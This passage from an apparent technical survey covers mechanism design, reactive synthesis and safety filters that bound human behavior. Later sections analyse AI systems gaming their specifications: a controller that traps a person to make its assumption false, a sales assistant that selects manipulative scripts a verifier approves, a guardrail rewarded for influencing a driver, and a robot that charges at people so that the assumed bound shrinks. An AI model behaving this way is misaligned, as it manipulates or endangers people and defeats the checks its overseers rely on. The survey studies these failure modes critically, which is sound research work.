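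Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio is never worse than this on any road network where travel times rise linearly with traffic. Let $f_e$ be the selfish traffic on road $e$, $f^*_e$ the planner's, $c_e$ the travel time, and $C$ the total time. Then

$$C(f) \;\le\; \sum_e c_e(f_e)\, f^*_e \;\le\; C(f^*) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,C(f)$$

The first step holds because every driver is already on a fastest route, so with travel times held fixed, no rearrangement could save time. The second follows from the straight-line travel times. Moving the last term to the left gives $C(f) \le \frac{4}{3}C(f^*)$.

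The bound doesn't require predicting which route anyone takes, but it depends heavily on how travel time increases with traffic. If travel time rises with the fourth power of traffic, as in a formula that traffic engineers often use, the total can reach about 2.15 times what a planner could achieve, and this ratio grows without limit as the power increases. The bound applies only to the total, so one person's trip can be much longer than it would be under the planner. The proof also assumes that drivers are selfish in the sense of minimizing their own travel time, so it doesn't cover a driver who blocks the road on purpose.

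### When some participants act arbitrarily

Byzantine fault tolerance allows a few participants to do anything but assumes the rest follow instructions. Kfir Eliaz, in *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (2002), assumes instead that the rest pursue their own interests. The designer knows only that at most $k$ of the $n$ participants are faulty, and looks for rules under which everyone else's best choice stays the same no matter who is faulty or what they do.

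Imagine seven neighbors who all know whether their well is contaminated. An official, who doesn't know, asks each of them and follows the majority. Two neighbors may answer at random or out of spite. If the other five are honest, one who considers lying can see that four honest reports will remain, which is still a majority. The lie would change nothing, so honesty costs nothing. With three faulty neighbors, a single extra lie could decide the outcome, and someone who sells the water might tell it. The official therefore needs

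$$n - k - 1 > \frac{n}{2}$$

Under this scheme, however, all seven could also settle on the same false report, and no single participant could then change the result by telling the truth. Removing such bad equilibria is harder, but Eliaz showed that a designer can do it for a broad class of goals if the faulty participants are a small enough minority and everyone but the designer knows the relevant facts.

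### Making the best choice obvious

A dominant strategy is useful for bounding behavior only if people play it. John Kagel and colleagues reported in 1987 that people in laboratory second-price auctions often bid more than the prize is worth to them, and many others have found the same since. Field studies have also found applicants to US medical residencies misreporting their preferences under rules designed to make honesty safe.

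Overbidding in a second-price auction can cost little, which makes the mistake hard to unlearn. Someone who values a prize at $10 and bids $11 loses money only if the highest rival bid is between $10 and $11, and then loses at most a dollar. A bounded-rationality envelope that allows errors costing up to a dollar would include this bid.

Bidders do better in an ascending auction, where the price climbs until only one person remains. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, offers an explanation. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, compared at the moment when the two first differ:

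$$\max_{\text{others}} u_i(\text{alternative}) \;\le\; \min_{\text{others}} u_i(\text{strategy})$$

When the price is $8, the bidder who values the prize at $10 gets nothing by leaving and can do no worse by staying with a plan to quit at $10. Above $10, staying can't bring a gain. In the sealed version, a bid of $11 might win at a price of $6, while a bid of $10 might lose, so the bidder has to compare the two against each possible rival bid to see that $10 is better. Li proves that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that someone unable to reason case by case could recognize as dominant. Optimists and pessimists should both choose them, since the best possible outcome of any alternative is no better than the worst possible outcome of the obviously dominant strategy.

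Li tested three pairs of rules in the laboratory. In each pair, honest play was dominant under both rules and led to the same outcome, but it was obviously dominant under only one. People played honestly significantly more often when doing so was obviously dominant, and the difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

Experimenters in Berlin later repeated the auctions with 66 to 72 people per format and added formats in between to find out which feature helped. In one added format, people submitted sealed bids and then watched the price rise as their bids were carried out. After the first three rounds, watching the price rise accounted for about half of the reduction in bidding errors, and seeing rivals drop out during live bidding accounted for almost 40%. Live bidding itself, which obvious dominance requires, added 12%, too little to distinguish from chance. The obvious formats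 had an advantage in the very first rounds, but not when an unfamiliar random markup changed the rules.

Ascending auctions clearly improve people's play, but this evidence suggests that much of the improvement comes from clear feedback. That helps designers who have to collect bids in advance and so can't run an ascending auction. It also means that a formal proof of obviousness can't replace testing the rules with the people who will use them.

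### The case for and against planning for the worst beliefs

Brooks and Du defend worst-case design as a way to find simple rules that keep working when circumstances change. They recount how the economist Roger Myerson bought computer time in the late 1970s to calculate optimal auctions for two buyers with two possible values each. In his first two runs, the buyers' values were correlated, and the seller earned as much as if the buyers had no secrets, as in the example with side bets. In the third, the values were independent and the seller earned less. Myerson built his theory on that harder case, and it led to ordinary auctions that work well in many other settings.

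Their formal approach defines a mechanism's *guarantee* $G(M)$ as the designer's lowest payoff over everything people might know and every equilibrium they might play. The *potential* $P(I)$ of a particular pattern of information $I$ is the highest payoff that any mechanism could achieve there. A mechanism's worst result can't exceed what it earns under $I$, so

$$G(M) \le P(I)$$

If a designer finds a mechanism and a pattern of information for which the two are equal, no other mechanism can offer a better guarantee. However, Brooks and Du keep some classical assumptions. They fix the distribution of values and assume that people's beliefs come from a shared starting point and that people reach an equilibrium.

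They also argue against their own approach, because a designer who follows it may give up a better payoff in almost every other case to avoid one far-fetched case, like LaValle's decision-maker who takes one euro rather than a friend's check. They advise looking at the worst case the calculation produces and, if it is implausible, narrowing the set and calculating again. That is reasonable, but it requires the judgment about plausibility that the method was meant to avoid.

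In another of their examples, two people can share the cost of a public good. It costs 1 and will almost certainly be worth, say, 0.8 to each of them. Either can always opt out for free, and if one does, the other would have to pay 1 for something worth 0.8. Both opting out is therefore an equilibrium, and the worst-case calculation predicts that nobody will build anything. Splitting the cost would leave them 0.6 better off in total, and many pairs of neighbors would manage to do it.

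Brooks and Du consider it a more serious weakness that they have no theory of when people fail to reach equilibrium. They prefer simple rules because people may not reach equilibrium in complicated ones, but laboratory overbidding shows that this can happen even in a simple auction.

### Guarantees that fail just outside the assumed set

A worst-case guarantee can also disappear when its assumptions are slightly wrong. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, consider a seller who knows only that the median buyer values a product at 100. The seller's best guarantee is an average revenue of 50 per buyer, which comes from charging exactly 100, because at least half of buyers will pay that. But if the median is 99.99, nobody might pay 100, and the guarantee drops to zero.

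The painting seller's price has the same weakness. If the high value is really 98, a price of 99 earns nothing. A price of 90 earns 60 instead of 66, but it still earns 60 if the seller has overestimated the high value by up to 10.

Small errors usually matter less in physical bounds than in bounds on people's decisions. If a person walks slightly faster than a robot's design allows for, the robot's safety margin shrinks slightly, but a one-cent difference in price can change a buyer's decision from yes to no.

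Ball and Kattwinkel find this fragility in well-known results on pricing, persuasion and delegation, and trace it to the worst case used in the calculation. If that case puts all its probability on a few exact values, the best rule is tailored to those values. They prove that, in a broad class of problems with payments, the guarantee is then either trivial or fragile. A rule may therefore be simple only because the worst case used to derive it was very simple.

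Some guarantees avoid this problem. If a seller knows the average value and a limit on its spread, the best rule draws the price at random from a range, and small errors do little harm. The same is true of linear contracts. If the agent's known action costs 26 instead of 25, the half share guarantees the principal 24 instead of 25. In a related model where the agent searches among projects, a different contract guarantees the principal the full 75, but an unnoticed rise in the known project's cost can leave the principal with nothing.

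To fix this, they guard against every distribution within a chosen distance of the original set. The guarantee then degrades gradually. The designer still has to justify the distance, but a mistake about it is no longer disastrous.

### What no rules can achieve

Some goals are impossible even for a designer who accepts all these drawbacks. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes are possible and people may rank them in any order, the only voting rules that make honesty a dominant strategy let one person dictate the result. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, generally no voluntary trading procedure always produces the efficient result without an outside subsidy.

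Philippe Jehiel and colleagues showed in 2006 that when people have several kinds of information that affect each other's payoffs, a designer who requires ex post incentives can generally achieve only outcomes that ignore this information. The oil auction avoids this problem because each company has a single number to report. Requiring rules to be obviously strategy-proof excludes even more. Li proves that no such rules can carry out Top Trading Cycles, a standard method for exchanging houses or similar goods, among three or more people.

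A designer can often avoid one of these theorems by allowing payments, assuming that people have only certain kinds of preferences, or accepting an approximately right outcome. Each option adds an assumption or gives up some performance.

Dominant strategies also protect the seller only against buyers who act alone. Two buyers who both value the painting at 100 would pay 100 in a second-price auction with no minimum. If one agrees to stay out, the other pays nothing and they can split the gain. Brooks and Du cite the argument that such *bidding rings* are realistic when auctions repeat and members take turns winning. A minimum price of 99 leaves a ring at most 1 to share. The side-bet scheme is much more vulnerable to collusion. If the buyers agree always to report 10, they collect 20 each and pay 10 for the painting, so the seller loses 30 every time.

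### What the designer must be able to enforce

Incentives restrict people only within the game the designer describes. Li notes that the rules have to cover the whole interaction, so that nobody can bribe a rival afterward or throw a brick through a rival's window.

The designer must also be able to observe whatever the payments depend on. Carroll's principal doesn't need to see the agent's effort but does need an accurate measure of output. The contract was not designed for an agent who can falsify the accounts.

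In his survey, Carroll gives an example where the only difficulty is measuring quality. A buyer and a seller agree to trade a part that does not exist yet. It will be worth 40 to the buyer if its quality is low and 60 if it is high, and they want the price to be 20 or 30 accordingly. Both will see the quality, but no court can judge it. John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed a solution in 1988. The buyer states the quality, and the seller may challenge a claim that it is low. If the seller does, the buyer pays a large fine and can then buy the part for 55, which is worthwhile only if the quality is high. The threat of a challenge gives the buyer a reason to tell the truth, and the court has to enforce only the fine and the price.

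This works only if each side is certain that the other saw the same quality. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that it can fail if there is even a small chance of misjudging the quality. A seller who sees high quality but hears the buyer report low quality can't tell which of them is mistaken, and becomes reluctant to challenge the report. The buyer can then once again profit from lying.

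People must also believe that the designer will follow the rules. In a second-price auction, a dishonest seller can invent a bid just below the highest one, and a bidder who suspects this has a reason to bid less. Li shows that obviously strategy-proof rules require the designer to make only promises that the affected person could catch the designer breaking. A bidder in an ascending auction can see the price and leave, without having to trust a calculation based on bids that only the seller sees.

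Even perfect enforcement affects only people who weigh the consequences. A factory can fine workers for reaching past a light curtain, and they may well do it less often. But the engineer still can't cite the fine as a reason to move the curtain closer to the press, because a fine doesn't prevent a worker from tripping.

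## Writing assumptions about people into a machine-checked proof

An engineer may have good reasons, from physics, custom or incentives, to think that people will stay within some bound, but software can use the bound only after someone writes it in a formal language. In *reactive synthesis*, the engineer writes a specification in logic, and a program either builds a controller that meets it against every behavior the specification permits or reports that no such controller exists. Whatever the controller doesn't control, including people, is called its environment. The problem goes back to the logician Alonzo Church, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave it its modern form, according to *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009).

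### Writing "always" and "eventually" in symbols

The usual language is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which describes an endless sequence of steps. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define its operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\,a$ | $a$ holds at the next step |
| $a \,\mathsf{U}\, b$ | $b$ holds at some point, and $a$ holds until then |
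| $\mathsf{F}\,a$ | $a$ holds now or at some later step |
| $\mathsf{G}\,a$ | $a$ holds at every step |
| $\mathsf{GF}\,a$ | $a$ holds again and again, without end |

Suppose a robot has to fetch supplies from a closet that has one door and room for one occupant. In each step the person moves and then the robot responds. Write $p$ for "a person is inside" and $r$ for "the robot is inside". The robot must never be in the closet with a person, and it must get in again and again:

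$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(p \wedge r) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{GF}\,r$$

If the person may do anything, no controller can meet this specification, because the person could walk in and stay forever. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021) gives a similar example where a person can always step into the robot's lane and force it to back up. Even when a controller exists, it may be conservative. In *Let's Collaborate* (2022), a robot arm that treats a person as an adversary builds an arch where the person can't reach it, even if the person wants to help, and this takes more energy.

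The engineer therefore adds a fairness assumption, that whoever is in the closet eventually leaves:

$$\mathsf{GF}\,\neg p \;\rightarrow\; \big(\mathsf{G}\,\neg(p \wedge r) \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,r\big)$$

An *assume-guarantee specification* has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold." With such a specification, the robot can wait beside the door and go in as soon as the closet is empty.

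The assumption that people eventually leave is a very wide behavior bound, since it allows them to stay for any finite time. But no recording could show that someone broke it, because the person might still leave later. An engineer who wants a testable assumption has to add a deadline, such as ten minutes, and then justify that number.

### Keeping the computation manageable

For LTL in general, the worst-case computing time is doubly exponential, growing roughly like $2^{2^n}$ with the length $n$ of the specification. For $n = 10$, that number has 309 digits. Most practical tools therefore accept only a fragment called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification can describe how things start, what may change from one step to the next, and what must happen again and again. The last part has the form

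$$(\mathsf{GF}\,\psi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,\psi_m) \;\rightarrow\; (\mathsf{GF}\,\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \mathsf{GF}\,\varphi_n)$$

where each $\psi$ is an assumption and each $\varphi$ a guarantee about a single moment. With this restriction, the time is only singly exponential in the number of yes-or-no facts the specification mentions, according to *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024). Ten such facts give at most 1,024 states.

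The algorithm works backward from the goal, much as a reachability solver works backward from failure. With one assumption and one goal, it counts a state as winning for the robot in any of three cases:

- **Goal:** the robot has reached the goal and can make sure the next state is also winning.
- **Progress:** the robot can force a move to a state closer to the goal.
- **Waiting:** the assumption does not hold at this step, and the robot can make sure the next state also falls under one of these cases.

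The robot can't collect supplies while someone is in the closet, so it has to wait. But the algorithm doesn't limit how long the robot may wait or what may keep the closet occupied.

### The robot that blocks the door

Once someone is inside the closet, the robot can park in front of the door and stay there. The person can't leave, so the closet is never empty again and the assumption is false. An implication with a false assumption is true, so the robot meets its specification vacuously, without ever collecting anything.

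Synthesis programs do produce such controllers. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) put two robots in a small maze, where each had to keep crossing a narrow middle passage to reach its own corners. They used a standard tool called Slugs to generate a controller for one robot, on the assumption that the other would keep reaching its corners. With that controller, the robot either parked in the passage or moved into one of the other robot's corners and stayed there.

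A blocking strategy is also easier to compute. In a maze with 20 rows, Slugs took 21 seconds to find a blocking strategy with 64 states. Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm took 201 seconds to find a strategy that let the other robot through, and it had 5,799 states. A search that favors small, quickly found controllers would wrongly pick the blocking strategy.

GR(1) tools usually use a stricter form of the implication than ordinary logic does, as Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues explain in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014). The robot must keep its safety guarantees as long as people satisfy the safety assumptions about them. So a robot that has shut someone in the closet still can't drive into them, but it can leave them there.

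### Assumptions that people can always keep

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, require that the environment be able to satisfy an assumption by itself, whatever the system does. A person could satisfy "the closet is empty again and again" by never going in. The engineer therefore has to apply the test to every situation that can arise, including the one with a person inside and the robot at the door, where the assumption fails. Writing $b$ for "the robot is blocking the door", a better assumption is

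$$\mathsf{GF}\,(\neg p \vee b)$$

The assumption is that, again and again, either the closet is empty or the robot is blocking the door. Someone inside can satisfy it by leaving when the door is clear. If the robot blocks the door forever, the assumption still holds, so the robot still has to collect supplies. It has to move because it can't collect them from the doorway.

Chatterjee and colleagues also compute assumptions automatically when a specification is impossible to meet. Their algorithm removes as few of the environment's moves as it can, then requires the environment to make some of the remaining moves again and again. Finding the smallest set of moves for that second requirement is NP-hard, but for simple goals, finding a set from which no move can be dropped takes polynomial time. Because the algorithm uses only the specification, it finds what the controller needs people to do,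 and someone still has to check whether they do it.

### Forbidding the robot to obstruct people

Majumdar and colleagues keep the original assumption but require the robot to always leave the environment some way to satisfy it. They add a fourth nested loop to the usual three, so that the robot may wait only where some sequence of moves by both sides would still lead to the goal. The worst-case running time grows at the same rate as before, although their program ran about ten times slower in some of the mazes.

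This requires only that a way out exist, not that the person can use it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a robot that must recharge before going on to its goal, but the only open route leads straight to the goal. A robot among people could similarly leave a staircase clear but block the ramp that a wheelchair user needs.

Neither remedy limits the delay, so a robot that traps someone in the closet for a week and then moves aside satisfies both. An engineer who has thought of this problem can forbid it directly by adding the guarantee $\mathsf{G}\,\neg(p \wedge b)$, which requires that the robot never block the door while someone is inside. The general remedies are more useful for obstructions that nobody has thought of.

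### When people break the assumptions anyway

The controller also has no obligations once people break an assumption on their own. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that has to work only while fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the controller could stop serving all of them and still satisfy its specification.

Some methods make the guarantees degrade gradually when people break the assumptions. A method by Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu builds controllers that keep every guarantee if people break safety assumptions at most $k$ times between long enough periods of compliance. Other methods count the steps in which people break an assumption and the steps in which the controller breaks a guarantee, and keep the second count low relative to the first. Counting works for a rule such as "nobody enters while the robot is inside", but not for "whoever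 is inside eventually leaves", because nobody can observe the moment it fails. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a robot that detects a broken safety assumption, relaxes it to include what it saw, and works out which new skills would let it finish the task.

### People with goals instead of adversaries

*As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) argues that identifying what people want is often easier than modeling in detail how they act. Several methods therefore replace the adversary with agents who pursue known goals.

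In *rational synthesis*, the program produces a strategy for the system and one for each agent, such that no agent gains by changing its own strategy. Fisman and colleagues give the example of two people sharing files. Each wants to download again and again, but can do so only when the other uploads. Suppose the first uploads once and then copies whatever the second did last. The second can then keep downloading only by continuing to upload, so both reach their goals.

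This cooperative version assumes that people accept the proposed strategies. A safety proof needs a stricter version, in which the system must succeed in every equilibrium, because people may settle into one that the designer didn't propose.

*Assume-admissible synthesis* needs less coordination. A strategy is *dominated* if another does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. In *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) assume only that people avoid dominated strategies, and look for a system that reaches its goal against all the strategies that remain. Blocking the closet fails this test because the robot has to collect supplies, not merely make an implication true.

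Their main example is a scheduler that serves requests from a device driver. Most of the other rules they compare allow a solution in which both follow one exact script and the scheduler refuses all further work if the driver departs from it. An assume-admissible scheduler instead has to serve any driver that makes new requests regularly and doesn't repeat one that is still waiting.

*Rational verification* checks a system that already exists. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies whether some Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, satisfies a given formula. If the formula describes an accident and the answer is no, no equilibrium leads to that accident. The answer is also no if the game has no equilibrium, so the engineer has to check separately that one exists.

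| Method | What people want | What people know | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR(1) synthesis | Anything; the worst case counts | Possibly everything, including the controller | Polynomial in the number of states |
| Rational synthesis | Goals the designer has written down | Everyone's goals and proposed strategies | Doubly exponential time |
| Assume-admissible synthesis | Goals the designer has written down | Their own goal, the possible moves and the current state | Polynomial memory; polynomial time for a goal of the form $\mathsf{GF}\,a$ |
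| Rational verification | Goals the designer has written down | The current state and the others' strategies | Doubly exponential time for LTL; polynomial for GR(1) with a fixed number of people |

These complexity results assume that everyone sees the whole state. Gutierrez and colleagues note that rational verification is undecidable when people see only part of it, so no algorithm can answer every case. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) lists some decidable cases of rational synthesis, such as an environment with only one agent.

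Assume-admissible synthesis seems the most suitable of the three for modeling ordinary people, who rarely know each other's strategies. But all three, like the security games that assume a perfectly rational attacker, leave out people who make small mistakes or have goals the designer missed. The goals are also all-or-nothing. A pedestrian's goal of crossing the road counts as fully met even if a bicycle hits them on the way, unless the designer writes avoiding collisions into the goal.

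### A robot that keeps a worker supplied

In *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions*, Schlossman, Kim and colleagues (2019) used Slugs to control a Toyota robot that brought work to a worker and carried finished items away. The robot moved between four positions in a line, with an inventory station at one end and the worker at the other. They modeled the worker's backlog in 30 units, and each delivery added 15.

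They assumed that nobody would enter a position the robot was moving to, and that anyone in its way would leave by the next step, since the robot would ask them to. They also assumed that the worker would finish at most two units while the robot made a move and at most five while it dropped off finished work, and that a drop-off would succeed by the second try.

In less than five seconds, Slugs proved that a controller could keep the backlog between 1 and 26 units forever while repeatedly returning finished work. The proof holds only if the backlog starts between 9 and 26 units. A backlog of 9 is just enough to last through two moves and two waits, which use two units each, before the robot arrives with more.

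The real robot then ran for 30 minutes and stayed within the limits. The worker took a three-minute break during the run, which the proof did not cover because the model assumed the worker was always there. A separate rule made the robot wait until the worker came back.

The study shows that a tool can handle a realistic task with a person in it, but Schlossman and colleagues call their backlog model a toy. The assumption about people in the robot's way is also easier to satisfy in the model than in a building. An obstacle in the model can vanish from any position, but a person between the robot and a wall in a narrow aisle may have nowhere to go.

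### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer should first ask the tool for one run in which all the assumptions hold. If there is none, the assumptions contradict each other and any guarantee can be proved from them. The run also has to include people doing what the assumptions describe, because "whoever enters the closet stays at least ten minutes" and "whoever enters the closet leaves within five minutes" are both true if nobody ever enters.

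To test whether the system can break the assumptions, the reviewer can replace all the guarantees with "false" and run the synthesis again. If the tool still finds a controller, that controller must work by making an assumption fail. In the closet example, the test finds no such controller from the initial state, because a person can stay outside, so the reviewer has to repeat it with someone already inside. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) presents an automated check that distinguishes violations the system can force from the start from those it can force only later. The paper also presents an audit that looks for places where the finished controller stops making progress. These checks cover only the moves in the model, so they would miss a robot that persuades someone to stay in the closet.

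Finally, the reviewer checks which assumptions the proof needs by deleting them one at a time, rerunning the tool, and leaving out each one that is unnecessary. Checking the eight environment rules in the Toyota study would take less than a minute at five seconds a run. The order of deletion can affect which assumptions remain, so it makes sense to try the most doubtful ones first. The engineer then has to rebuild the controller from the shorter list, because the old one may still rely on an assumption that the guarantee doesn't need.

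## Bounding people whom the AI system can influence

An online shop wants to replace its search page with an AI sales assistant that plans whole conversations. To prove that the assistant will not ruin anyone financially, the engineer assumes that customers never spend more than twice the budget they state at the start. None of the 20,000 past customers in the shop's records exceeded that limit, but they all used the search page. The assistant can persuade people to raise their budget or take out a loan, and the records include no one who faced that kind of persuasion.

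Searching for the best approved plan makes the problem worse. Suppose the assistant can choose among 1,000 sales scripts, ten of which would push some customers past the bound. A script picked at random would have only a 1% chance of being one of those ten. But the verifier assumes that customers stay within the bound, so it approves all 1,000, and the assistant picks the one that brings in the most money. The ten scripts are likely to rank near the top by revenue because they lead people to overspend. The robot that parked in front of the closet door made its assumption false with a move that was in its model, whereas the assistant can do so in ways that its model leaves out.

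The engineer could fall back on physical limits, which hold whatever the assistant writes. For example, a customer can't spend more than the bank will release, but that limit still allows the customer to empty the account. If the bound includes everything a person is able to do, no message is provably safe, because someone could respond even to "good morning" by doing something disastrous.

The severity of this dilemma depends on how the harm happens. A robot hurts people by hitting them, and it can still work while assuming a generous upper limit on walking speed that holds even if it startles someone. The dilemma is much worse in advice, sales and politics, where the harm is something the person decides to do, because any bound wide enough to hold even after the system persuades someone must include the harmful decision.

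### A game that includes beliefs

Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac extend reachability analysis to such cases in *Human-AI Safety*. Their model has three parts that change over time: the state of the world $s$, the person's internal state $z^H$ (beliefs and intentions), and the AI system's internal state $z^{AI}$. For a chatbot, $z^{AI}$ can be the network's encoding of the conversation so far. The system has direct access only to $z^{AI}$, which changes after each exchange:

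$$z^{AI}_{t+1} = f^{AI}(z^{AI}_t, a^{AI}_t, a^H_t, o^{AI}_t)$$

Here $a^{AI}$ is the AI system's action, $a^H$ is the person's action, and $o^{AI}$ is anything else the system observes. A person's action can be a typed message, a rating or a purchase.

The behavior bound is a set $\hat{A}^H(z^{AI})$ of "allowable" human actions, which depends on the system's current picture of the situation. The designer can include every action or exclude some, such as harming oneself while aware of the danger.

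Failure means that a person's critical need goes unmet, for example through injury or financial ruin. The system often can't observe this, so Bajcsy and Fisac define a second failure set, $F^{AI}$, which contains the internal states in which the system judges that a failure may have occurred. The safe set is then

$$\Omega^* = \{\, z^{AI}_0 : \exists \pi^{AI} \;\; \forall \pi^H \;\; \forall t: \; z^{AI}_t \notin F^{AI} \,\}$$

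where $\pi^H$ ranges over all ways of choosing allowable actions. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. Telling the child to get a bowl is harmless at that moment, but the child may get a metal one and later put it in the microwave. A system that looked ahead would ask for a microwave-safe bowl.

Their main theorem concerns a safety filter with a fallback policy and a monitor that predicts whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action. If the system starts in a state that the monitor rates as safe, it never enters $F^{AI}$, whatever the unfiltered system proposes and whatever the person does within the allowable set. As with ISAACS, a poor fallback only makes the filter more conservative, provided the monitor accurately predicts when the fallback would fail.

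The theorem is about the system's internal state. It carries over to the person only if everything the person does is in the allowable set and the system's state is in $F^{AI}$ whenever the person comes to harm. A planner can undermine both conditions. Suppose the designer leaves actions that people know to be dangerous out of the allowable set. Once the chatbot has warned the child about metal, its internal state may record the child as informed, and using the metal bowl would no longer be in the allowable set. A warning buried in the ninth line of a long reply could have the same effect on that state as one the child read. If the child gets burned and never mentions it, the system may stay outside $F^{AI}$, so a planner that only has to avoid $F^{AI}$ has no reason to ask.

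The paper's equation for the value function also leaves a gap, because it takes the worst case over the person's actions but the average over the system's observations. Suppose two observations are equally likely, and one leads to a state with a value of 3 and the other to a state with a value of −1. The average is 1, so the monitor allows the action, even though failure is unavoidable half the time. For the theorem to hold, the monitor would have to check the worst observation too.

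Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned models to provide only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and they warn that others could use the same methods to manipulate people. They are still cautiously optimistic, partly because a filter treats all plausible responses alike, which makes its predictions harder to exploit. This argument holds when the set of plausible responses is fixed, because the system gains nothing by making a response less likely. It is less convincing when the set depends on the system's past actions, because the proof no longer covers a response once an action has pushed its probability below the cutoff.

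### A guardrail with no adversary in its equations

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a filter of this kind for agents that run on language models. Bajcsy and Fisac are among the authors, but the value function is different:

$$V(z^{AI}_0) = \max_{\pi^{AI}} \; \min_{t} \; \ell(s_t)$$

The 2024 game also minimizes over everything the person might do, but this paper's method does not. A footnote points to the minimax version for cases where the system is unsure of the true state, but the paper doesn't use it. The equations include people only as part of the environment that turns the system's advice into physical actions. The guardrail therefore has no guarantee against an adversarial user, and its results apply to the simulated settings in which it was tested.

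The guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes such as collisions. When it steered a simulated car among obstacles using only text descriptions, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the car's true position failed in 13.2%, and GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, failed in 59.4%. In a simulated shop, ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight shopping carts within a $50 budget.

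These are good results for such a small model. But ReGuard's monitor detected only 56% of the actions after which its fallback failed, and the filter theorem depends on the monitor predicting these failures correctly.

The third test is the most relevant to influence. In it, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver played by another language model, which stayed fixed. The researchers supplied the correct steering action, so ReGuard only had to phrase the advice.

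| Simulated driver | Failures without ReGuard | Failures with ReGuard | Share of steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Listens only to advice that seems urgent | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

For the second driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. A good passenger might be just as emphatic, but the training signal measured only how close the car came to a collision, so ReGuard would have received the same reward for inventing dangers if that had worked as well. When a guardrail's score depends on what a person does next, training it for safety also trains it to influence that person.

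### When the bound depends on the robot's plan

A person and a robot arm are reaching for objects on the same table. If the robot heads decisively for one of two bottles, the person may take a mug instead. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, use this effect to narrow the behavior bound. Their method, SLIDE, feeds the robot's plan $\mathbf{u}_R$ to a neural network that predicts several kinds of response $\theta$, and then sets

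$$U_H(\mathbf{u}_R) = \bigcup_{\theta \,:\, b(\theta) \ge \epsilon} U_H(\mathbf{u}_R; \theta)$$

Here $b(\theta)$ is the robot's belief that the person will respond in way $\theta$, and $U_H(\mathbf{u}_R;\theta)$ is the range from the smallest to the largest control among the likely movements of that kind. The robot learns to reach an object safely even if the person takes the worst action in this set. On average, the set covered about 40% of the person's physical range, compared with more than 60% when the network ignored the robot's plan.

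Each row of the table comes from 1,000 simulated trials.

| Controller | Simulated person | Collisions | Robot reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full worst case | Avoids the robot's kind of object | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Forecast that ignores the robot's plan | Avoids the robot's kind of object | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | Avoids the robot's kind of object | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
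| SLIDE | Never changes objects | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| SLIDE | Goes for the robot's object | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was clearly faster, and five extra collisions in 1,000 trials could easily be chance. Even the worst-case controller collided, because all of these controllers rely on neural networks that only approximate the solution of the game. Collisions doubled when the simulated person deliberately went for the robot's object, an increase that chance would not readily explain. The study did not test the worst-case controller against that person, so it is unknown how much safety the narrower bound gives up in the case that matters most. No real people took part, and the researchers had programmed the simulated person to give way.

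The equations also put no cost on making the person give way. In one run, the person was reaching for a blue bottle, the robot took it, and the person switched to a yellow mug. That is a small loss, but the incentive is general. With a bound that depends on the plan, the usual guarantee becomes

$$\exists \pi \;\; \forall h \in B(\pi) \;\; \forall t: \quad x_t(\pi,h) \notin F$$

and the robot can meet this more easily by choosing a policy that makes $B(\pi)$ small. The mobile robot that travels at 1.5 meters a second and brakes at 3 meters per second squared needs a gap of 0.875 meters if people may walk toward it at 1 meter a second. Suppose recordings show that when it drives straight at people, they always back away at half a meter a second or more. The required gap is then only 0.17 meters, so charging at people becomes provably safe. Someone who freezes at that distance gets hit at about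 1.1 meters a second.

SLIDE partly protects against this, because it keeps every response to which the robot still assigns enough probability. When the simulated person refused to switch, the robot backed off and chose another object. A stricter rule would require each plan to be safe even if the person carries on as though the robot were not there. In the example, the robot would have to allow for people who stand still, which takes a gap of at least 0.375 meters. The engineer can also count a blocked path or a lost object as a failure, but then has to list the losses that matter.

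### How far AI systems can move people

A narrow bound on people's behavior would be fairly safe if AI systems could hardly influence anyone. The evidence on such influence differs greatly between conversations designed to persuade people and other settings.

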